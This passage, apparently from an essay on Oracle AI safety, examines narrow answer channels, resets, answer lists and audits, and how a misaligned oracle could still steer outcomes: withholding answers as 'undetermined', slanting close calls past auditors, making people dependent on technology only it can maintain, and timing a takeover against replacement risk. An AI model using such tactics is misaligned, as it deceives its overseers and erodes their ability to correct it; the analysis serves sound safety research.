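Some estimates now exist of how much these models affect events inside a company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an investigation at Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It concluded that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research.

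The evidence behind this is hard for outsiders to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

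Charnock and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic, whose staff reported on average a fourfold gain in productivity from a model called Mythos Preview. This figure and the doubling measure different things at different times, but a gap between them is to be expected, because a researcher who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for computers, colleagues and experimental results. Some of a model's effect on individual tasks is lost before it reaches the outcome that the company cares about, and the same would be true of any effect that a misaligned model was trying to have.

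A doubling is still a very large effect for a model that the public cannot use. This influence is not evidence of steering, since a faster computer would also speed up research, but it does show that the most heavily guarded models are useful because they affect a great deal.

Developers now use their AI systems to help build the next ones, which is almost the reverse of what Chalmers recommended. He wanted the first systems to be averse to creating successors. Amodei (2026) proposes a modest restriction on the practice in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable but argues for slowing it down, and he wants legislation to include speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on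 making future models more capable.

Like the rules in the 2012 study, the waiting period is a rule about which questions to ask, but it lasts only two weeks and leaves every other subject open. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds it wholly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically by his own account, that there would be six more generations of Claude once AI begins improving itself in earnest, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days. Each wait might let people find an obvious fault in a new model, but it would do little about a model whose bad effects appeared only in its successors.

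Laws have begun to cover internal use as well. Charnock and colleagues describe a California law, SB 53, that requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from such use and to submit quarterly summaries. A European code of practice calls for developers to describe how they have used a model, including in building and evaluating other models. Neither specifies exactly what developers must disclose. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report, among other things, how long their models work without human steering and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. These figures would give outsiders some idea of how often people still examine a model's results before using them, as Drexler proposed.

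Mills reports an arrangement that would come closer to the narrow oracle. Companies would keep their strongest models in-house and give outsiders access through products for particular fields, such as science, mathematics or business. Customers could ask only about the subjects each product covered. The companies' own staff, who ask how to build the next model, would face no such limit.

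## What an AI can do with answers of a few bits

Developers can also try to limit an AI's influence by shortening its answers instead of restricting its subjects. The argument is meant to cover any channel, even a lamp that shines either red or green. If a misaligned AI could not steer anything with such a lamp, people would have one safe way to consult it.

### Counting bits

A bit is the amount of information in an answer that picks one of two equally likely possibilities. Any question with a finite list of possible answers breaks down into yes-or-no questions. The questioner divides the list in half, asks whether the right answer is in the first half, and repeats until one answer remains. Polish television dropped its version of the game Twenty Questions after two mathematicians began playing it this way. They narrowed down where the word fell in the alphabet and could find any word in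 fewer than twenty questions.

Each further yes-or-no answer doubles the number of possible sequences, so twenty answers select one of 2^20, or 1,048,576. With enough questions, an oracle could even send a ten-page plan through the lamp. Five answers can distinguish 32 letters and punctuation marks, so a plan of thirty thousand characters would take 150,000 questions. At one question a minute for eight hours a day, that is about 312 working days. People would have to keep questioning a machine they distrust for all of that time.

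But the number of sequences is a poor guide to influence, because different sequences may lead to the same result. *Empowerment* (2013) describes a measure that allows for this, called empowerment, which is the channel capacity between an agent's actions and its later sensor readings. It is roughly how much the agent's choice of action can change what it later observes. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with a hundred available actions. If they all have the same effect, its empowerment is zero. If one has a different effect, the agent effectively has two choices, so its empowerment is one bit. Suppose a committee asks an oracle twenty yes-or-no questions about a project and approves it if more than half the answers are yes. The oracle can give over a million sequences of answers but has at most one bit of influence over the decision.

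Counting bits can also make an AI's influence look too small. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out that empowerment measures possibility, not reward. A choice between tea and coffee therefore counts as one bit, and so does a choice about whether to build a dam that would flood a valley where fifty thousand people live. An AI that decides whether the dam is built has far more influence than one that writes a library of books that nobody reads. However, the AI with the lamp has to wait until somebody asks about the dam.

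### What a narrow channel prevents

In their 2012 study, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom gave two advantages of narrowing an oracle's channel: persuasion would take longer, and independent experts could study each answer. Both seem right. Persuading a guard requires giving reasons and answering objections, which is hard to do with a single "yes". And a panel can spend a month on a one-word answer, but could hardly spend a month on every page of a long report.

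Limiting an AI to short answers helps less if people need many of them. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong notes that letting an oracle give a probability to three significant figures is riskier than allowing only a yes or no, though people would then need fewer follow-up questions. Three figures allow roughly a thousand values, or about ten bits. If people would otherwise ask ten yes-or-no questions to learn the same thing, the narrow channel lets through as much information. Its main benefit is then that people can stop and think between answers.

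### An oracle that keeps some answers to itself

Neither advantage deals with what the answers are about. The 2012 study's main example is an oracle that may say only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". It could push development in one direction by answering "undetermined" to selected questions, without making any argument.

Suppose a health ministry asks such an oracle a hundred questions about new drugs and a hundred about preventing disease. The oracle knows the answers to eighty in each group. It gives all eighty answers about drugs but only twenty about prevention, and says "undetermined" to the rest. Every yes and every no is correct. Drug researchers can now abandon the approaches that fail and pursue the ones that work, while prevention researchers are still running trials to find out which are which. When the ministry sets its next budget, drugs look like the better investment.

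Experts who studied each answer separately would find nothing wrong. "Undetermined" is very hard to refute because it is a claim about what the oracle knows, not about medicine. Even if the oracle may report only whether it has a proof that a separate program has checked, it can still withhold a result by choosing not to look for a proof.

Armstrong suggests testing a random selection of an oracle's answers after it has given them. He thinks that if people asked only questions they could eventually solve themselves, and thoroughly tested a thousand of the answers, they would have a good estimate of the oracle's trustworthiness, however many questions it answered. The ministry's testers would miss the slant if they tested only the yes and no answers. They would also have to work through the "undetermined" questions and find out whether the ones about prevention were really harder than the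 ones about drugs.

They might well be harder, and that makes the slant difficult to prove. Tools with no aims can leave a similar pattern. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) examines 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as other scientists and received nearly five times as many citations, though some of this advantage may reflect which scientists take up new tools. AI-assisted work also moved towards the areas richest in data, and the range of science as a whole narrowed. This suggests that research can move towards the areas where help is available without anyone planning it, so a ministry that noticed such a shift would have an innocent explanation for it.

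### Lists of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a more systematic version of the narrow channel, the low-bandwidth oracle. It must choose its answer from a permitted list, L, and its builders make sure that nothing on L could lead to its release. They might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. Or L might be a list of companies, and the oracle might be asked which company's shares will do best over the next week.

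"Dangerous" here means leading to the oracle's escape. A company's name is unlikely to help the oracle escape, so it can safely go on the list, but it can still lead people to move a great deal of money. Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise that because people always see this oracle's answer, a prediction may be self-fulfilling. They recommend questions whose best answer would be the same whether or not the oracle spoke. They write that the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely just by naming it.

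Suppose an oracle is asked which of two companies' shares will gain more in a week. If it stayed silent, company A's shares would gain 10 per cent and company B's would gain 8. If being named adds one percentage point, only A is a correct answer, because naming B would raise its gain only to 9. If being named adds five points, either answer would prove correct, because naming A would raise its gain to 15 and naming B would raise its gain to 13, above A's 10. The oracle could then choose between them based on any other preference and still have a perfect record.

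A list that is safe for one question may also be unsafe for two. When people ask two questions, the oracle's output is a pair of answers from L × L, the set of all possible pairs, and the builders have checked only the single answers. For example, two railway lines may cross, each with a signal that can show red or green. Either signal can safely show green while the other is red, but if both show green, two trains may collide.

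Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a question that has 1,024 possible answers, or ten bits. The builders are confident only that messages of up to five bits are safe, so they ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each half is one of 32 permitted messages, but together they form one of 1,024 longer messages that nobody has declared safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke see no problem if the builders can verify the first half before they ask for the second. But if the builders cannot judge the first half until the second arrives, each oracle could supply part of a dangerous message.

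The possible combinations of answers soon become too numerous for people to inspect. Four answers, each chosen from a list of 32, can be combined in 1,048,576 ways, as many as the answers to twenty yes-or-no questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend breaking a large question into small ones whose answers people can verify one at a time, and they want each reward to depend on a single answer. Many important questions can't easily be broken down this way. A government can ask separately about ports, schools and taxes, but it may not find out whether any of the advice was good until it has followed all of it.

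### Resetting the machine between questions

People could also reset an oracle after every answer, returning it to its state before the question. Armstrong thinks this would prevent certain long-term plans from emerging. If Vinge's prisoner forgot each note as soon as he had sent it, he would struggle to spread a scheme over a hundred notes.

The world outside does not reset, though, and the oracle can learn about it from the questions it receives. For example, a question about extending a power station implies that somebody has built one. Some aims also need no memory. An oracle that always slightly prefers one kind of answer will have the same preference after every reset, so its answers can keep pushing in the same direction.

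*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) works out what resets can achieve in a formal model of an AI that only gives advice. The main quantity in the model is reliance, the share of the person's choices that follow the advice. The AI's messages can raise reliance. In Oberman's example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard, worthwhile task and an easy, worthless one. Without advice, the person would always pick the hard task, but the AI recommends the easy one.

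The AI earns approval in each round, and earns more from a person who relies on it more. It can give an ordinary answer or one designed to build reliance. With the second, it loses 0.1 units of approval at once but closes one per cent of the remaining gap to complete reliance, which slightly raises its approval in every later round. Approval in each later round counts for five per cent less than in the round before. Building reliance in the first round gains the AI later approval worth about 0.097 in a fifteen-round session, which is less than the 0.1 it loses, and about 0.102 in a sixteen-round session, which is more. Resetting after fifteen rounds therefore removes the incentive. Without resets, Oberman's formulas imply that the AI would spend its first 64 rounds building reliance, until the person followed its advice about 47 per cent of the time.

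This AI has only three messages, as many as an oracle limited to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Limiting the effect of each single message would not protect the person, because that effect depends on reliance, which grows from one message to the next. In this example, however, Oberman assumes that one of the messages builds reliance and that reliance never fades. A bare "yes" cannot flatter anyone, but a long run of correct answers could earn trust.

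The model's resets are also stronger than those Armstrong had in mind, since they return the person's reliance to its starting level, whereas wiping a machine's memory does not make its users trust it less. Oberman notes that influence within a session can be large if the user trusts the AI from the beginning, and that no reset undoes the effects of past advice.

A short list of allowed answers can sometimes work against the AI. In another of Oberman's examples, the AI wants a person to do A but can only send the message "do B". The more the person obeys, the worse the AI does. So if the builders of a low-bandwidth oracle knew which answers a misaligned AI would want, they would gain more from leaving those out than from shortening the list.

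### Ten grants

Suppose a foundation funds one research programme a year for ten years. Each year it asks an AI to choose between two candidates, one that needs enormous computers and one that does not. The AI may reply only "the first" or "the second", so its ten answers can form 1,024 sequences. The AI's goal is to make the country's science dependent on such computers.

The AI cannot choose the computing candidate every year, because the foundation will see how the programmes turn out. Suppose one candidate is plainly better in six of the ten years, and the computing candidate is better in three of those six. In those six years, the AI recommends the better candidate to protect its reputation. It can choose freely only in the four years when the candidates look equally good to everyone else, which leaves it 16 possible sequences of recommendations instead of 1,024. If it picks computing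 in all four, computing gets seven of the ten grants. A foundation that tossed a coin in those four years would have given computing five on average.

Two extra grants in a decade are far from control. They would advance the AI's goal only if it is right about several things outside the foundation. If another funder supports whatever this one turns down, the extra grants may change very little. If the early winners train the scientists who write the later proposals, one grant in the first year could matter more than three near the end. The AI must also care about the country's science ten years from now, not only whether the foundation likes its latest answer. A general preference for computing would survive a reset every year, but a plan to fund one programme in the second year because another will need its results in the seventh probably would not, unless the later proposal mentioned the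 earlier one. As with the hundred towns and their power grids, small influence can produce a general trend much more easily than it can carry out an exact plan.

An auditor would find six good recommendations and four defensible ones. Four close calls all go the same way by chance one time in eight, so this would raise little suspicion. The auditor also would not know to look at computing. If they checked a hundred unrelated features on which the candidates differed, such as the region or the lead scientist's age, they should expect twelve or thirteen to show an equally consistent pattern by chance. Pooling records would reveal far more. If twenty foundations consulted the same AI, each had four close calls, and all eighty went to computing, chance could not plausibly explain the result.

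Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest another check for this sort of question. The foundation would fund both the programme the oracle recommends and one chosen at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. This would detect an AI that recommended poor programmes, but not this one, because its choices in the close years are as good as the alternatives.

The foundation could also put the question to several different AIs that cannot communicate, as Armstrong proposes in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. He reasons that a lie would work only if they all happened to tell the same one, which is unlikely when answers run to ten pages. The check is weaker over a narrow channel, because a question with two possible answers has only one wrong one, so any AIs that lie about it will agree. The foundation could still use disagreement, by treating a split among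 the AIs as a close call and tossing a coin. If the AIs split in all four close years, the coin would take away every free choice the misaligned one had, and the foundation would lose almost nothing if the candidates really are equally good. It would lose much only when one AI had seen a real difference that nobody else could see, which is when a superintelligence's advice would be most valuable.

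## Technologies that people later cannot do without

A foundation that came to distrust its AI adviser could stop consulting it and lose little, even after ten years of slightly slanted advice. An AI is in a much stronger position when people depend on it. People depend on a technology or an AI when giving it up would do them more harm than they are able or willing to accept. The fifth premise of the argument is that people do not notice what is happening or cannot undo the results. Dependence would make the second half of that premise true even if everyone had noticed.

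In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong warns that an oracle could talk its way out of its box or hide flaws in brilliant technology, or that it might become so important to the economy or society that "we dare not turn it off, whatever it does". He gives the last danger only half a sentence and doesn't explain how an oracle would become that important. It would probably happen in several steps, and people would take most of them.

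### Wheat that needs a new answer every few years

Suppose an agriculture ministry asks an oracle for wheat that resists rust, a fungal disease that can destroy a harvest. The oracle designs a variety that no known rust can infect and that yields a third more grain. It does well in trials, and farmers switch to it because those who do earn more than their neighbours.

Ten years later, seed companies no longer grow the old wheat varieties, because nobody orders them. Many plant breeders have retired, and universities have closed the courses that trained them, because graduates couldn't find work. Since each field now yields more, the country has built houses and planted forests on a quarter of its wheat land. Even if every farmer went back to the old varieties, the harvest would be a quarter too small.

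But rust evolves, and eventually a strain infects the new wheat. When this happens to ordinary wheat, breeders develop new varieties. No breeder understands how the oracle's wheat resists rust, so only the oracle can restore its resistance. The ministry now has to ask it for a new variety every few years and accept whatever comes with it. If the next variety grows only with a fertiliser that nobody makes yet, the country will build a factory to make it.

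An oracle with aims of its own would gain a lot once people could not do without the technologies it suggested, even though it had only answered questions. Its early answers had to be attractive enough for people to choose them over the alternatives, but its later answers would not need to be, because those alternatives would be gone. The oracle would then have control, rather than just the ability to steer, because the outcomes it prefers would stay likely even when people resisted.

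The wheat is dangerous because only the oracle can maintain it, but people can depend on a technology without depending on any one adviser. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts even transformative technologies such as electricity as "normal". Hardly any country could give up electricity, but thousands of engineers and many competing firms know how to keep a grid running, so none of them can dictate terms.

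### When each safeguard stops working

Suppose that once most farmers have adopted the new wheat, the country's capacity to run the old system shrinks by 10 per cent a year. This capacity includes seed stocks, breeders and testing stations. After *t* years, the share of capacity left is 0.9 to the power of *t*.

| Years since general adoption | Old capacity left | Options still open to the ministry |
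|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Go back to the old wheat, or turn to a rival |
| 5 | 59% | Go back to the old wheat, or turn to a rival |
| 7 | 48% | Turn to a rival |
| 12 | 28% | Neither |
| 15 | 21% | Neither |

A trial protects the country only before year 0. If the ministry tests the wheat on fifty farms for three years, it will learn about yield, taste and safety. It won't learn about dependence, because every other farm is still growing the old wheat and keeping the seed companies in business, so the country can easily go back. It may not be able to after general adoption.

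The country can return to the old system only while that system can still feed people. Suppose it could get through the change back on imports and stored grain, as long as the old system supplied half the usual harvest. The old system's capacity falls below half during the seventh year, so the country can no longer go back after that.

A rival supplier, such as a foreign breeder or another company's AI, remains an option for longer, but it also needs local seed, staff and testing stations. If it needs 30 per cent of the country's original capacity, this option disappears during the twelfth year. After fifteen years, about a fifth of that capacity is left. If the ministry then began rebuilding it by 10 per cent a year, getting back to half would take more than nine years, and people would still need food during that time.

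These thresholds are invented, and different ones would change the dates, but the ministry would get little warning in any case. In the fifth year, harvests are excellent and both options are still open. By the seventh year, one is gone, even though nobody decided to give it up and the oracle may not have answered any questions in between.

The ministry could slow the loss by paying some farmers to keep growing old varieties and some universities to keep training breeders. If this reduced the loss to 3 per cent a year, 63 per cent of the old capacity would be left after fifteen years, and going back would remain possible for nearly twenty-three years. Many governments already maintain seed banks, which preserve the seeds but not the skills of the people who bred them. A scheme that also preserved those skills would cost money every year and show no benefit until something went wrong, so finance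 ministers would be tempted to cut it.

### Signs of dependence so far

OpenAI encountered a small case of dependence when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It removed older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which some users had come to treat as a friend. Many demanded it back, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. It said only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, though partly because free users no longer could.

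The protest over GPT-4o shows that people's attachment to a model can make its owner reverse a decision, even with no sign that the model planned it. The second retirement shows that this attachment protected the model only weakly. Losing GPT-4o hurt some people badly, but OpenAI and nearly all of its customers could do without it, whereas a ministry could not do without its wheat supplier.

Some professional skills may fade much faster than 10 per cent a year. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards, a fall of about a fifth within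 months. The study was observational, so changes in workload or in the patients could explain some of the fall. Doctors may also recover a lost habit with practice, which would be much easier than reopening a university course after all its teachers have retired.

AI companies use their own products heavily. Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). This figure measures use, not dependence. To measure dependence, Anthropic would have to switch Claude off for a month and see how much its engineers could still do.

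### Dependence that nobody planned

The wheat story would go much the same way if the oracle had no aims. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that ordinary incentives could cause something similar across the economy, culture and government, even if no AI sought power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that institutions serve people partly because institutions need people. A person can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because the buyer earns a living too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of its output for more than a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. People also direct institutions on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit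 and colleagues think that being needed may matter even more, and that people overlook it because they have always been needed.

If AI can do most work more cheaply than people, institutions will need people less. A company that insists on close human oversight will lose business to one that does not, and a state that relies on human officials and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. Institutions could then act more independently of people, much as states funded by oil revenue can act more independently of their citizens because they depend less on taxing them.

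The country in the wheat example would lose its breeders even sooner because people stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". A student who thinks AI will be breeding wheat in ten years chooses another subject now. The country then runs short of breeders before AI can replace them, which gives it another reason to develop the AI faster.

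Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one institution would protect people from another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. The income solves people's economic problem but weakens them politically, because they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

People may never recognise this outcome, since nobody intends it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and attributes it to many agents, with no single defining event. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within five, ten or twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

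*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed critique, accepts that people may stop earning wages but denies that everyone would lose power. It argues that some people will still own land, companies and AIs. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and if they do, governments can tax those wages at more than half. People with money will also decide what kinds of films, news and companions are worth making. The critic therefore expects a small number of people to hold power. This would be bad for nearly everyone else, but some humans would still be in charge. The few dozen people who run the leading states and companies could ask truthful AIs where events were heading and agree to change course. The critic guesses that if AIs are technically aligned, a future in which all humans lose power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe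 caused by misaligned AI.

One of Kulveit's co-authors gives a partial reply in an online discussion, *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, arguing that even if everybody had an AI that faithfully represented them, those AIs might not solve problems that require people to act together. The co-author imagines several local governments in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might use cleverer threats and commitments that make a settlement harder to reach. The co-author is unsure which would happen and thinks it depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. Owners also need courts and police to enforce their claims, and Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to give AI much of that work too.

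Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios make people too passive, with each change strengthening the next and meeting no resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on AI. Jedlička therefore thinks a smooth transition to a society run by machines is unlikely, at least without attempts at serious revolt.

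This objection seems right about how smoothly adoption would go, but the history is less encouraging about the result. Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. He also expects people who work for AI companies or rely on their services to defend AI, since they will have an interest in keeping the system going. Early choices can also be hard to reverse, even when they were not superior to the alternatives. The Gauge Act of 1846 settled which railway gauge Britain would build, and the Union's victory in the Civil War helped make the same gauge standard in the United States, where more than twenty had been in use. Protesters have the most to offer while the old system still works. In the wheat example, they could demand a return to the old varieties in the fifth year, but by the fifteenth year that return would cause a famine.

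The critic suggests that people can deal with gradual problems as they emerge, but this works only if they see the trouble before they lose the means of correcting it. They would certainly understand the problem better once it had begun, and they would have better AI to help them. But the ministry lost its ability to go back while harvests were still excellent.

Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right, no AI would have controlled anyone. The AIs in their account greatly influence what happens, but none of them has to direct events toward a goal. The account matters to the argument about oracles because it describes a world in which most of what a misaligned AI would have to do to gain control has already happened.

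### Authority that people hand over knowingly

People might also give decisions to AI on purpose because they think it would decide better. AI leaders were already arguing about this in public by 25 November 2026, when Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once the cars have proved safer than human drivers. By the same reasoning, if AI could prevent disasters better than anyone else, refusing to give it control would be irrational or even unethical.

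Mills cited Amodei as saying in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety depend on a decision. Mills also cited his remark that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A slide several years old, which came out in a lawsuit, described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", whereas the defenders of Oracle AI wanted the box to keep the machine from ruling.

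By then, executives at other companies had objected to the general idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

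Amodei replied on the day Mills's article appeared. Castro reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". He opposes letting AI govern, but often favours letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) also reports Amodei's complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its report.

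The two sides may disagree less than this suggests. Altman has called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", which is close to Amodei's stated position, and both companies sell products that automate more and more work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, makes a concrete proposal for shared standards that would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) rejects Amodei's denial and thinks that Amodei's writing reasonably suggests support for a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

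Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is useful for a single decision but harder to apply to many. Breeding wheat is clearly a task, but after fifteen years whoever does it can make a government build a fertiliser factory. A country could reject every proposal to let AI govern and still reach much the same position by delegating tasks one at a time. Amodei does accept some limits on tasks, saying it may make sense to slow or stop certain uses of AI to protect jobs, and to keep people supervising AI that builds its own successors.

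Some writers also defend a deliberate handover. The critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that refusing to hand control to an aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, if people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could establish this, what democracy would mean afterwards, and when most of humanity would have agreed to it. Her first question matters most for the argument about control, because a misaligned AI would have good reason to want people to believe it was aligned.

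Some people who expect a handover don't want one. An employee at a large AI company told Teslo that the permanent disempowerment of humanity was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball calls this attitude the industry's "silent consensus" and says people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Their belief may be self-fulfilling, since it gives them little reason to keep alternatives going.

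### Telling the cases apart

If a country depended on an AI's wheat, an observer could not easily tell whether the AI had planned this, parliament had voted for it, or nobody had planned it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AIs, and the amount AIs spend without supervision. These figures would show how much people relied on AI, but not how that reliance came about.

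If people knowingly handed over decisions, there should be records of it, including a law or contract, a prior debate, and a list of the decisions they gave up. The law or contract might also say how they could take those decisions back. If nobody can find such records, people probably did not choose the arrangement, even if they now approve of it.

If nobody planned the dependence, it should appear wherever the incentives are the same. Breeding courses would also close in countries that had never consulted the oracle, because students there would read the same forecasts. Countries that bought their wheat from different AIs, or from software too simple to have aims, would lose their old breeding capacity at about the same rate.

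To find out whether the AI planned to make itself needed, the ministry would have to look at the designs it passed over. Suppose that in forty cases it could have offered an equally good variety that human breeders knew how to maintain, and in thirty-eight of them it offered one that only it could maintain. The ministry could then repeat some of the questions and tell the AI that an independent institute would do all future upkeep. An AI that merely favoured clever designs would give the same answers, while one that wanted to be needed would have less reason to repeat them. A superintelligence might recognise the test, however, and adjust its answers.

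Even a clear slant would not prove that the AI had its own aims, because the company that owns it makes money when customers have to come back and may have trained it, deliberately or not, to give answers that bring them back. For the ministry, the difference matters mainly because it affects the remedy. A regulator can fine a company and order it to publish its designs, but neither measure would do much about an AI that had its own reasons for making people dependent.

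### Whether an AI could bring it about on purpose

A plan that takes fifteen years seems to require predicting what a society will be like by then, and people are very bad at this. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. The forecasts were hardly more accurate than chance, and less accurate than simple rules that extended past trends.

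More data and better methods do not always improve predictions much. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*, gave 160 teams thousands of facts about children in more than 4,000 families and asked them to predict how the children would be doing at fifteen. The best machine-learning models did only slightly better than a simple formula that used four facts. A superintelligence would do better than those teams, but it might not be able to predict much further ahead. If forecast errors double every year, starting with information a thousand times more exact extends the forecast by only about ten years.

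Planning is also harder to practise than most skills. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. Steering a country for fifteen years is a very open-ended task. However, this evidence is about the AI of 2026, and the argument concerns a superintelligence.

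A defender of the argument can reply that the AI does not need to foresee much. Dependence is a general trend, like the total of a hundred towns' decisions, and can come about in many ways. If farmers reject the wheat, the AI may be more successful with medicines, software or power stations. It can also correct its plans when a ministry comes back every few years for upkeep, since each visit brings news of what has happened and gives the AI another chance to act.

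This is a good reply, but it makes the AI's role smaller. Suppose a country already has a 90 per cent chance of coming to rely on AI for its food, whatever any particular AI says. The AI's steering gain over that outcome cannot be more than 0.10. It would mostly be asking for what was going to happen anyway, like Dahl's man on the street corner who told drivers to keep to the right.

The AI would also need people to rely on it in particular. If five companies offer equally good systems, each may start with a 20 per cent chance of getting the wheat contract, so each has much to gain by steering. But an easy way for a competitor to win the contract would be to offer wheat that needs less upkeep. People could still come to rely on AI in general, but such competition would make it much harder for any one AI to become impossible to refuse, unless all the systems had the same goal.

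An AI that waits also risks being replaced by a newer model. Suppose it could openly attempt its goal now, with a 5 per cent chance of success, or wait fifteen years until people depended on it and then have a 90 per cent chance. If its yearly risk of replacement is 10 per cent, it has about a 21 per cent chance of lasting that long, so waiting gives it about a 19 per cent chance of success. If the yearly risk is 40 per cent, waiting gives it about 4 chances in 10,000. The two choices are equally likely to succeed when the yearly risk is about 17.5 per cent.

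Current models face something closer to the higher figure. GPT-4o lasted 21 months in ChatGPT from its release to its final retirement. Frequent replacement therefore makes waiting a poor strategy for a misaligned AI and gives it a reason to act early. This is probably better for people, because an early attempt would be more likely to fail and would reveal what the AI wanted. Waiting could still work if the AI's successors share its aim, since only the aim would then have to last fifteen years. Companies already use their models to write training data for the next ones, which could pass such an aim on.

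Kapoor and colleagues give a more general reason to expect time for correction. They think AI will transform society, but at a pace set more by how fast people and organisations change than by AI's abilities. AI may find new drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They also call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Paying farmers to keep growing the old wheat would be a simple form of resilience.

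If organisations are slow to adopt the wheat, the ministry has more years to notice a problem, but they may be just as slow to give it up. The delay could also change, and Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether drug testing could be faster. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects much faster change. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) describes a meaningful risk that AI's abilities will accelerate so quickly that people irreversibly lose control in the very near future. He thinks AI could fully automate AI research within several months to several years, though he calls his forecast extremely uncertain. Faster AI progress would bring the ministry its new wheat sooner, but training a plant breeder would probably still take years.

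## How far AI has been shown to change people's minds

The farmers in the wheat story didn't need persuading, because the new variety paid better. Persuasion matters more when somebody is determined to resist, such as a guard ordered to keep the AI in its box or a minister who has promised to bring back the old seed. For a long time, the best-known evidence that an AI could persuade such people came from a game played by humans.

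### Five games with a gatekeeper
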